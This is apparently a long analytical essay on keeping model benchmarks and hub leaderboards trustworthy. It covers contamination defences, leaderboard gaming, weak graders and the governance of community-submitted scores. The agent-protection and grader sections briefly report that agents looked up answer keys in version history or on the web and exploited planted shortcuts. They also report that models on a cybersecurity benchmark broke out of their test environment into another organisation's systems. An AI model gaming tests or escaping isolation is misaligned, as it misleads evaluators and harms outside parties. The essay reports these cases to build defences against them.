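|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | Copying the questions | Training on their sources or on similar questions | Outsiders can't repeat the test or check the answer key |
| Fresh questions | Training on questions before they exist | Practice on similar older questions | Old and new scores are comparable only if old models retake the test |
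| Restricted downloads | Automatic collection by web crawlers | Anyone with access who shares a copy | Small, but each evaluator needs permission |
| Marker strings | Accidental use by developers who filter for them | Paraphrases and copies without the marker | None |

A marker string is a unique line of random characters placed in every test file. Developers can exclude any document that contains it from their training data, and a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on a file containing it. Adding a marker string takes so little work that every benchmark should have one, but the method relies on developers to look for it.

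Hidden tests give the strongest protection against copying. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, Vals.AI and Scale AI used private questions for their rankings, while Hugging Face kept to public ones. A hub can run downloadable models on its own machines without showing the questions to their makers, but to test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the company that sells it. Hidden questions don't fit Community Evals, where anyone can run a test and submit the result. They also make mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could not have found the wrong answers in MMLU's key if it had been secret.

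A user in the discussion about merging suggested a compromise that splits a benchmark into a public part and a private part that its owner never publishes. Anyone can reproduce the public score, and a model that does much worse on the private part deserves investigation.

Using fresh questions keeps the test more open, because the owner can publish each set after replacing it. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records when each problem came out, so readers can count only those newer than a model's training data. However, the models must be run again on each new set. By the earlier estimate, a short test of 10,000 small models costs at least $4,800, mostly for loading them, so a new set every month would cost about $58,000 a year.

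A hub could also search each dataset for copies of well-known test questions when someone uploads it. This takes much less compute than testing every model trained on the dataset, and the uploader can easily verify an exact match. Such a search would have found the TruthfulQA questions in Nectar before dozens of models inherited them. It would miss paraphrases and any training data that people don't share.

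Agent benchmarks also need protection during the test, because a model with tools can look up the answers. Angulo and colleagues describe cases where the solution was still in the software's version history, or the agent found the benchmark and its answers on the web. Removing old files and cutting off the internet prevent most of this, and the evaluator can check the agent's log for signs of a search. But isolation can fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems, although investigators disagree about whether they reached an answer key.

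## Keeping the ranking from being gamed

A maker can raise a model's rank without training it on any test questions. The maker can use the leaderboard's scores as hints, publish only the best of many versions, train for the type of question on the test, or benefit from a grader that accepts bad answers. Much of this is ordinary development work, and none of it requires an intent to cheat, but it can still rank a worse model above a better one.

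### Learning the answers from the scores

Suppose a benchmark has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The evaluator keeps the answers secret, but anyone can submit a list of answers and get back a score. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. About half of the lists score slightly above 50%. The contestant keeps those lists and, for each question, picks the answer that most of them give.

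Each of these lists agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list would score about 61% on this answer key but 50% on new questions, because the contestant has learned only about this key.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this attack and show that the false gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of questions. The damage, known as adaptive overfitting, comes from using earlier scores to design each new model. Testing many models is much less harmful if nobody adjusts them in response to the scores. If the contestant had fixed 1,000 models in advance and tested each once, there would be at least a 95% chance that every score was within 3.6 points of its true value. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) draws the same distinction.

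A developer who tries 50 small changes to a model and keeps those that raise its score will also keep some that helped only by luck.

The Ladder is a rule that limits how much each submission reveals. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} [S_t]_\eta & \text{if } S_t > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

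Here $S_t$ is the submission's actual score, $R_t$ is the displayed score and $\eta$ is the margin. The square brackets mean rounding to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.

Since a good margin is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from the answers. The margin is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new submission and the previous best. Suppose Heron-Maths has 64% on the 1,000-question exam, and its maker submits a new version that gets 53 questions right that the old one got wrong, but loses 47 that the old one got right. Its actual score is 64.6%, but the margin is 1 point, so the leaderboard still shows 64%. If it had gained 60 and lost 40, the leaderboard would show 66%.

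The Ladder mostly defeats the random-guess attack, because each lucky improvement makes the next one harder to get. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 secret labels. The attacker's score was strongly inflated under the system used by Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, but only slightly under the Ladder. When they used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboards of a real Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 submissions, only a few places in the top ten changed, so the rule seems to do honest contestants little harm. That contest had little overfitting in the first place, so it can't show how much the rule helps in practice.

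The rule also has a mathematical guarantee, in which the error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than its square root. But for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the guarantee still allows an error of more than 20 points, so the simulation is better evidence that the Ladder works on a test of this size.

A contestant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone opens ten accounts, the evaluator needs ten times as many questions. This is a serious weakness on a hub, where anyone can register. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version of the Ladder that applies the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of each contestant, so it does not matter who owns which account.

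### Why Kaggle had little overfitting

Kaggle's contests are a good test of how much harm repeated submission does. The site splits its secret test data into one part that sets the public ranking during the contest and another that is used only once, to decide the final ranking. If contestants had adapted to the first part, their scores should drop on the second. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings in 120 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

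*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says this result "deeply surprised" its authors. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined a related problem, in which an automatic search picks training settings that look better on the validation data but do worse on new data. It found no such loss in about 60% of searches.

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation. If contestants only check whether a new version is well above their previous best, and ignore small changes, they are in effect following the Ladder rule themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another, which is that models making mostly the same mistakes amount to fewer independent attempts. This should help on a hub too, since many fine-tunes are nearly identical to their parents. Most of the other conditions are different:

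| | Kaggle contest | Public benchmark on a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Secret | Usually public |
| Number of attempts | Limited by the site | Unlimited on the maker's own machine |
| Final ranking | Separate questions, used once | The same questions |
| Training data | Supplied with the contest | Chosen by the maker |
| Test size | Often thousands of items | Sometimes only a few dozen |

The Kaggle study is therefore a good argument for reusing a large secret test, especially if separate questions decide the final ranking. It provides little evidence about public benchmarks. The Ladder can't protect those, because a model's maker can download the answer key and calculate exact scores themselves.

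*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes choosing training settings by test score as common practice, and notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect on a ranking when every maker does this. If all the scores rise by about the same amount, the order could still be right. But a hub hosts models from both companies that can afford thousands of trials and students who run one, so the gains are unlikely to be equal.

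Fresh questions help against gaming as well as leaks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into practice material after each round of a contest.

### Publishing only the best version

Someone who can test many versions of a model in private can also choose which score the public sees. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

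Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these match-ups, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions under aliases and published only their preferred version's rating. In the first three months of 2025, they counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private versions from universities.

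To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The identical copies' ratings had margins of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap between them is ordinary chance, but a company that can hide the lower rating still benefits from it.

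Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but they report the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank as new votes came in.

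A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would on average be rated about 13 points too high. That is enough to gain a few places where models are close together, but it is far less than 100 points.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a false gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the Arena, separates lucky ratings from real differences between versions. If the 27 versions really differ, private testing helps a company find the one that voters like best, and the note describes this as part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if readers only want to know which model Arena voters prefer, but that model may be no better at other work.

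The public may also get a different model from the one that earned the rating. In April 2025, the Arena's operators said the Llama 4 Maverick on their leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version available on Hugging Face.

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege for a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider can test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine versions for Cohere in 2025. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has its reputation to defend.

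Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every tested version's score permanently and to cap private versions, for example at three per provider at a time. LMArena promised a milder change. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the winner's score will count as provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after release. This should remove most of the luck from the winner's score, but the scores of the rejected versions stay hidden.

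Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of the Arena's data, partly because the site showed their models more often. This part of the dispute doesn't apply to an automatic benchmark, where every model answers the same questions.

Private selection carries over to a shared hub and is harder to control there, because the maker of an open model can privately test any number of versions and submit only the best, without the hub's operator knowing how many it tried. New votes gradually correct a lucky Arena rating, but a lucky score on a fixed test stays too high until the evaluator retests the model on fresh questions. On 1,000 questions, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 3 percentage points too high if their errors were independent, or about half that if any two versions gave different results on one question in ten.

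A hub has an advantage over the Arena if it tests the same weights that people download, because a maker then can't earn a score with a special version and release a different one.

### Merges and fine-tunes made for the leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard's tests were public, so makers could tune their models to the tests. Merging made this easier, because a hobbyist could make dozens of merges without any training, run the benchmarks on each and upload the best. Other people could then merge the winners again. This helps explain why some of the highest-ranked models had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning and merging.

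Merging top-scoring models also resembles the majority vote in the random-guess attack. Each parent reached the top partly through ability and partly through luck on these particular questions, and the merge may inherit both. This fits Hugging Face's warning that merges tend to score above their actual performance. But merges also inherited leaked questions, which would inflate their scores too, so the warning doesn't show how much of the excess came from tuning.

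Makers can also tune a model to a benchmark without copying any of its questions. Open Evals notes that even choosing training methods by their results on a benchmark slightly biases the final score on it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, which compares web documents with benchmark questions and trains the model on the closest matches. Even the closest matches were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for leaked questions would probably not flag them.

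### Training on the test's kind of task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this wider practice "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer examples to a model's early training and choosing training data by how it affects benchmark scores. They do not consider it cheating, but they object that models have had different amounts of it, so comparing scores partly measures how much of this training each model received.

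They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used to train it, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

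The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 problems for mathematics. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the gap almost disappeared. The table shows the size of the gap in points, including results for five of the six tests from the leaderboard's second version.

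| Test | Gap before practice | Gap after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, rewritten in MMLU's format | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, rewritten in MMLU's format | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The ARC and HellaSwag results are the best evidence that the newer models had learned a format and not just memorised questions. These tests normally compare the probabilities of whole answers without listing the options, and newer and older models did about equally well that way. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by more than 11 points on the same questions. When they tested MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead fell to less than a point.

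The researchers also created the gap themselves by fine-tuning some of the older models on the practice data. These models then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the older models that had not been fine-tuned. The lead disappeared when the researchers gave both groups the same further practice.

The evidence is weaker for the leaderboard's later tests. The gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH shrank by a third or less and remained statistically significant. The practice questions may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, since most had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6. Even on GSM8K, a real difference is possible. In a related analysis, newer models' estimated lead after practice was zero, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so they could still have been about 6 points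 better or worse.

### Is equal practice worth the cost?

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy more widely. They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion weights separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked how closely the model rankings matched across benchmarks.

The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs on average, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If rankings carry over this well, an evaluator needs fewer benchmarks, which would offset some of the cost of the practice.

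Fine-tuning every model would be expensive. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 H100-hours for fine-tuning and 400 for testing. At $2.50 an hour, the fine-tuning cost about $25,000 and the testing $1,000. Fine-tuning 10,000 similar models would cost between $2.7 million and $4.5 million, depending on whether the 10,000 hours included the 36 chat models they also studied. Small models would cost less to fine-tune, especially with adapters, which Zhang and colleagues used, but 10,000 of them would still cost far more than the few thousand dollars needed to give them a short test.

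Many benchmarks also lack training data. Zhang and colleagues considered only those with at least 1,000 training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a method that needs only one example from the benchmark. The method then trains the model on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning before the final evaluation. This made the rankings on two mathematics tests agree much better, but it still requires training every model.

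For most models on a hub, equal practice would also measure the wrong thing. Someone who downloads Heron-Maths wants to know how well it does mathematics now. Giving Heron, Heron-Med and Heron-Maths the same mathematics training would erase much of the difference their uploaders worked to create. Equal practice is more useful for someone choosing a base model to fine-tune, but a hub has far fewer base models than models derived from them. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend using it alongside ordinary testing, not as a replacement.

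For the other models, a cheaper check is to ask some of the questions in a second format. If a model leads only when it can answer with a letter, it has probably learned the multiple-choice format better than the subject.

### Graders that accept bad answers

An automatic grader checks only part of what makes an answer good. A coding benchmark may run each program on a handful of inputs, so a program that works only for those inputs passes. A language model used as a judge may give an answer high marks because of its style. If developers train their models against such a score, or use it to pick the best of many versions, they will favour whatever the grader rewards, even when it does not solve the task.

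Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions marked by a language model. Increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena fairly objects that this is not evidence about human votes on the Arena itself, but the result is directly relevant to automatic benchmarks that use a model as judge. The experiment does not show whether the judge accepted bad answers or the model became better at this type of question.

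Agents have more opportunities to game a ranking because they can run programs and inspect files while they work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to measure how agents exploit them. It also reviews how information about a test can reach a model. Training and test data may share a source, test examples may be near-copies of training examples, or the model may query the same grader repeatedly. An agent that can check its score without limit could overfit within a single task, much like the contestant with 1,000 lists. Limiting the number of checks and marking the final answer on separate data would prevent most of this overfitting.

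Evaluators can find many weak graders before launch by giving them answers that should fail, such as an empty reply, a copy of the question, confident nonsense or a program with a known bug. After launch, they should read some of the highest-scoring answers and regrade a sample with a different grader. A model that loses far more points than other models under the second grader may have been exploiting flaws in the first.

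### Defences and their limits

Several of these defences work only if the evaluator keeps some questions secret.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The Ladder rule on a secret test | Learning the answers from small changes in score | One person using many accounts, unless the rule applies to each place on the leaderboard |
| Separate secret questions for the final ranking | Inflated scores from repeated submission or lucky selection | Practice on the same type of question |
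| Replacing the test after each round | Gradual adaptation to one set of questions | Adaptation within a round |
| Publishing the score of every submitted version | Hiding bad results | Private tests on the maker's own machine |
| Testing the weights that people download | Entering a special version that users never get | Tuning the released version to the test |
| Equal practice before testing | A lead that comes only from more practice on the task | Grader faults, and it is expensive for thousands of models |
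| Asking questions in a second format | A lead that depends on one format | Tuning to both formats |
| Giving the grader answers that should fail | Known ways of earning marks without solving the task | Faults that nobody thought to test |

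## Publishing, disputing and withdrawing scores on other people's models

Some defences against gaming depend on publishing scores that a model's maker would rather hide. A hub-wide evaluation would produce many more of these scores, because it would also test models whose owners never asked for it, such as a student's abandoned fine-tune or a company's failed experiment. Hugging Face's 2022 service, Evaluation on the Hub, kept a score off the model card until the owner approved it, while its Community Evals shows the score immediately and lets the owner take it down.

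### Approval in 2022, removal in 2026

In 2022, the service proposed each score in a pull request to the model's repository, no matter who had asked for the test. According to von Werra and colleagues, the score appeared on the model card and the dataset's leaderboard only if the model's owner accepted the pull request. The pull requests were public and stayed readable after they were closed, so an owner could keep a bad score away from most visitors but could not erase it.

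Under Community Evals, a user can run the test anywhere and submit a small results file as a pull request. The file only has to include the benchmark, the task and the score, according to Hugging Face's documentation. While the request is open, the score appears on the model's page with the label "community" and counts towards the benchmark's leaderboard. If the model's owner closes the request, the score disappears from public view. If the owner accepts it, the score stays but loses the label. Readers then have to check the file's history, or its source link if it has one, to learn that someone other than the owner ran the test.

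Hugging Face also lets a benchmark's maintainers hide any model from their leaderboard, for instance because they dispute its results. The models below it move up, and the hidden model's own page stops showing its results for that benchmark to the public. Hiding a model applies to all of the benchmark's tasks, so maintainers can't use it to remove a single doubtful score.

The two systems differ most when the owner doesn't answer a request. In 2022 the card stayed empty, whereas today the score stays up indefinitely. Most models on the Hub have hardly any users, and many of their owners have probably stopped checking for requests, so what the public sees for those models depends on the default.

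### One wrong score under three sets of rules

The sentiment model from the earlier example gets 88% of the tweets right but scores 55% if a program reads its labels in the wrong order. Suppose a user makes that mistake and the tweets are an admitted benchmark under Community Evals.

In 2022, the 55% score would have gone into a pull request. The owner would have noticed the label mix-up, explained it in a comment and closed the request, so the model card would never have shown the wrong score. The request and the service's saved predictions would have stayed readable, so anyone could have matched the labels correctly and calculated the 88% score without running the model again.

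Under Community Evals, a user's score of 55% appears on the model's page as soon as they propose it. The model's owner can ask for a correction, close the request or add their own score of 88%. But if the user hasn't published the model's answers, the owner has to repeat the test to show what went wrong. If the owner has lost interest in the model, the 55% score stays until the user withdraws it or the benchmark's maintainers hide the model.

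The documented rules do not stop anyone from proposing a rejected score again, and this could easily happen by accident. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that turns records from the coalition's shared database into pull requests in bulk. Before proposing a score, the tool checks the model's repository and open pull requests for existing scores and flags any conflict. The guide does not mention closed requests, so the tool might treat a score that the model's owner rejected as new. The tool also waits for confirmation from the person submitting the scores, not the model's owner.

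Every Eval Ever, the shared database, has a third set of rules. Batzner and colleagues do not delete or overwrite records. If the owner objected to the 55%, the maintainers could mark the record as disputed, link it to the discussion and invite the owner to submit another result. Once everyone agreed that the labels were reversed, the maintainers could mark the record as retracted and give a brief reason. If both sides had used valid methods, the maintainers would keep both results without choosing between them.

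| | Evaluation on the Hub, 2022 | Community Evals | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner does nothing | Only the pull request shows the score | The model's page and the leaderboard show it | The database shows it |
| The owner objects | The owner closes the request, which stays readable | The owner closes the request and the score disappears from view | The record stays, and maintainers can mark it as disputed |
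| Both sides agree it is wrong | The owner closes the request | The user corrects the score or the owner closes the request | Maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason |

The database's rules look like the best of the three for a faulty run, because later readers can see both the score and why it was wrong. But the rules are untested. Batzner and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no dispute had yet come up. Someone who downloads only the scores would also miss the "disputed" mark, because it goes into a field for additional details.

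### Who decides what counts as a benchmark

Anyone can propose a score, but only for a benchmark that Hugging Face has admitted. OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026) covers 11 official benchmarks, up from four at the launch. The number may have grown since.

Benchmark developers apply to join Hugging Face's shortlist in a Hub discussion titled *New Benchmark Dataset*. A Hugging Face staff member admitted Encyclo-K, a test of knowledge, and asked its developers to submit scores for the models they had tested. But the company told the makers of FINAL Bench, which tests whether models notice and correct their own errors, that it was limiting the number of benchmarks for now so that it could "grow the ones we already have". The developer of a 209-question test on Taiwanese law pointed out that the shortlist had no legal benchmark and none in Traditional Chinese.

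Limiting the number of leaderboards is reasonable, since a few well-filled ones are more useful than hundreds with three models each. But it also means one company chooses which skills and languages people can compare, and applicants find its requirements hard to work out. The only official instruction is to get in touch, so when Gong asked the company to admit a benchmark on CT scans, in *Add haifan-gong/CTGroundBench to the Benchmark allow-list*, another forum user had to piece together the usual procedure from three earlier cases.

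In those cases, staff asked the benchmarks' authors to send their results to the repositories of the models they had tested. This works for open models, but models available only through an online service usually have no repository on the Hub to hold a score. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam therefore doesn't show how the open models compare with most of the best closed ones.

### What the "verified" badge proves

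A score can also carry a "verified" badge if its results file contains a valid token showing that the evaluation used the testing software Inspect and ran on Hugging Face Jobs, a service that runs users' programs on the company's machines. This should stop people from making up scores.

The token shows that one run took place, not that a second would give the same score, so Hugging Face's claim at the launch that the badges "prove that the results can be reproduced" is too strong. Its guide to the leaderboard data calls these results "independently verified", but the published condition for the badge doesn't require an independent person to run the test. The maker of Heron-Maths could run the test ten times and submit only the best result with a genuine badge.

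The badge is no evidence against contamination either, because the run would still qualify if Heron-Maths had trained on every question in the test. A verified score can also be far too low, for example when someone runs a chat model without its template.

The results file also has no separate entry for the version of the model, although it has an optional one for the version of the dataset, so readers may be unable to tell whether the owner has replaced the weights since the run. They could compare the date of the run with the repository's history, but the date is optional too, and if the submitter leaves it out, the Hub uses the time when they added the file.

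A missing badge is weak evidence against a score. Under the published condition, only runs with Inspect qualify, so results from a benchmark with its own testing software can't earn a badge. WildClawBench, one of the three benchmarks in the reply to Gong, has its own software.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* offers a similar mark to organisations that submit results through their own Hugging Face accounts. That checkmark confirms only who submitted the results, so a company that exaggerated its scores would also get it.

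The leaderboard data shows which entries are verified, so anyone can count them, but the documentation gives no totals for results or verified results. Hugging Face could easily publish the verified share for each benchmark, which would show readers how many of the scores they have to take on trust.

### Licences, gated models and requests not to be tested

An open licence generally lets anyone run a model, and reporting the score usually needs no further permission. Evaluators who accept special terms to get the weights may have agreed to stricter conditions, so they have to keep track of what they agreed to for each model. Shared results rarely help with this, since an average of only 3% of records gave the model's licence across the 31 reporting formats that Batzner and colleagues collected.

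Some owners gate their models, which means that users must request access and their software must present a personal token. In Hugging Face's *meta-llama/Llama-2-70b-hf is set as "Private or deleted"*, users noticed that Meta's Llama 2 models had disappeared from the default view of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's software could not access the gated models and had classed them as private or deleted. Staff wrote an exception for them because they considered the models too important to the community to hide. An unknown uploader with a gated model would probably not have got an exception.

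Some organisations did not want their models on the leaderboard, and Hugging Face's code for it included a list of models whose owners had asked people not to submit them. Respecting such requests avoids conflict, but a general right to refuse would appeal most to makers who expect a bad score. One compromise would be to skip the test and show publicly that the owner had refused it.

Benchmarks can have restrictions of their own. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require users to accept conditions before downloading the questions. Users must request access to Gong's CT benchmark, so that the conditions of the dataset it builds on still apply. Its licence permits only non-commercial use, and it is debatable whether a company's automatic testing of models on its own hub counts as non-commercial.

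For a test of thousands of models, the simplest policy is to skip any model or benchmark with unusual terms. This leaves gaps unrelated to quality, so the evaluator should list what it skipped and why.

### Who benefits from control over scores

People choosing a model want bad scores to stay public, especially when the only other scores come from its developer. Reuel and colleagues found that results reported only by developers were much more common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). If an owner removes an outsider's score, the owner's score is therefore more likely to be the only one left on an agentic benchmark than on a safety benchmark.

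Owners have good reason to want some control over published scores, because a faulty run can make a decent model look useless. When 01.AI models scored zero because of a colon, the company could explain the problem to its customers. But a student may have only one public score, and if it is wrong, potential users may never try the model. A right to reply would address much of this harm, while a right to remove the score would address all of it but also protect owners whose models really are bad.

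Benchmark authors know their test best and can spot results that break its rules, but they may also have their own models in the ranking. GSM8K, for example, is in OpenAI's account on the Hub, so the company could in principle hide a competitor's open model from that leaderboard. The published rules do not require maintainers to give a reason for hiding a model.

Hugging Face sets these rules, admits the benchmarks and sells the computing time that a verified badge requires. It is also about to become part of Nvidia, whose mathematics models once led a column of the Open LLM Leaderboard. None of this shows that Hugging Face has treated anyone unfairly. A public log of hidden models and rejected benchmarks, with the reason for each decision, would make favouritism much easier to detect.

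### Central testing or collected scores

Von Werra and colleagues argued for central testing in 2022. It makes results easier to repeat and lets the operator measure speed or bias as well as accuracy. Community Evals instead relies on scores from many people, which costs the host far less and can add benchmarks that no central team has time to run. According to InfoQ, early reactions to Community Evals were limited but largely positive.

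Scores are harder to compare when they come from many sources. Each benchmark in Community Evals has a single named testing framework, yet some already have several results for the same model from different agent harnesses. Hugging Face staff have asked submitters to name the harness in a short note, but these notes don't affect a ranking by score alone.

Collected scores also skew towards well-known models. In the Every Eval Ever database, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. Many of the results for obscure models come from central testing. The second Open LLM Leaderboard alone supplied about a quarter as many results as Reuel and colleagues audited.

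The owner's right to remove scores adds a bias of its own. Suppose outsiders test many equally good models whose scores would average 60%, and different prompts and luck spread the results with a standard deviation of 4 points. If every owner removes any score below 60% and the results follow a normal distribution, the average of the remaining scores is

$$60 + 4\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 63.2$$

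If only half of the owners select scores this way, their models will score about 3 points higher on average than equally good models. The 2022 rules allowed the same selection on model cards, but researchers could correct for it by going through the closed requests.

Community Evals stores scores in the model's own repository, so an owner who deletes the model probably deletes its scores too. The Open LLM Leaderboard kept results in its own tables, and visitors could still see private or deleted models by changing a filter. Keeping these results visible is useful when other people have already built on a deleted model, as they had with Marcoroni-7B-v3, the suspected source of contamination in many merges.

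A mistake in central testing, by contrast, affects every model, as the faulty mathematics marking on the Open LLM Leaderboard did. But Hugging Face could correct every model's score at once, whereas the same mistake in collected scores might need a separate correction for each model. Model owners also depended on Hugging Face for smaller changes. To update an entry, they had to ask for its removal and then submit the new version.

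Central testing seems the better way to compare ordinary models on a hub using short tests, while collected scores could cover expensive or specialised benchmarks that the operator can't run. The operator could also use central reruns to settle disputes. By the earlier estimate, a short test of a small model costs about 50 cents, so the operator could offer every owner a free rerun with settings the owner specifies. If the first score was wrong, the operator would remove it from the ranking but keep it in the record with an explanation. A rerun on an agent benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars, so the person disputing the score might have to pay for it.

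A rerun can show that someone reversed the labels or left out the chat template, but it can't settle disagreements like the one over LLaMA 65B's MMLU score, where both scoring methods were reasonable. In such cases the host would do better to publish both scores with their settings, and to use the same method for every model in the ranking.
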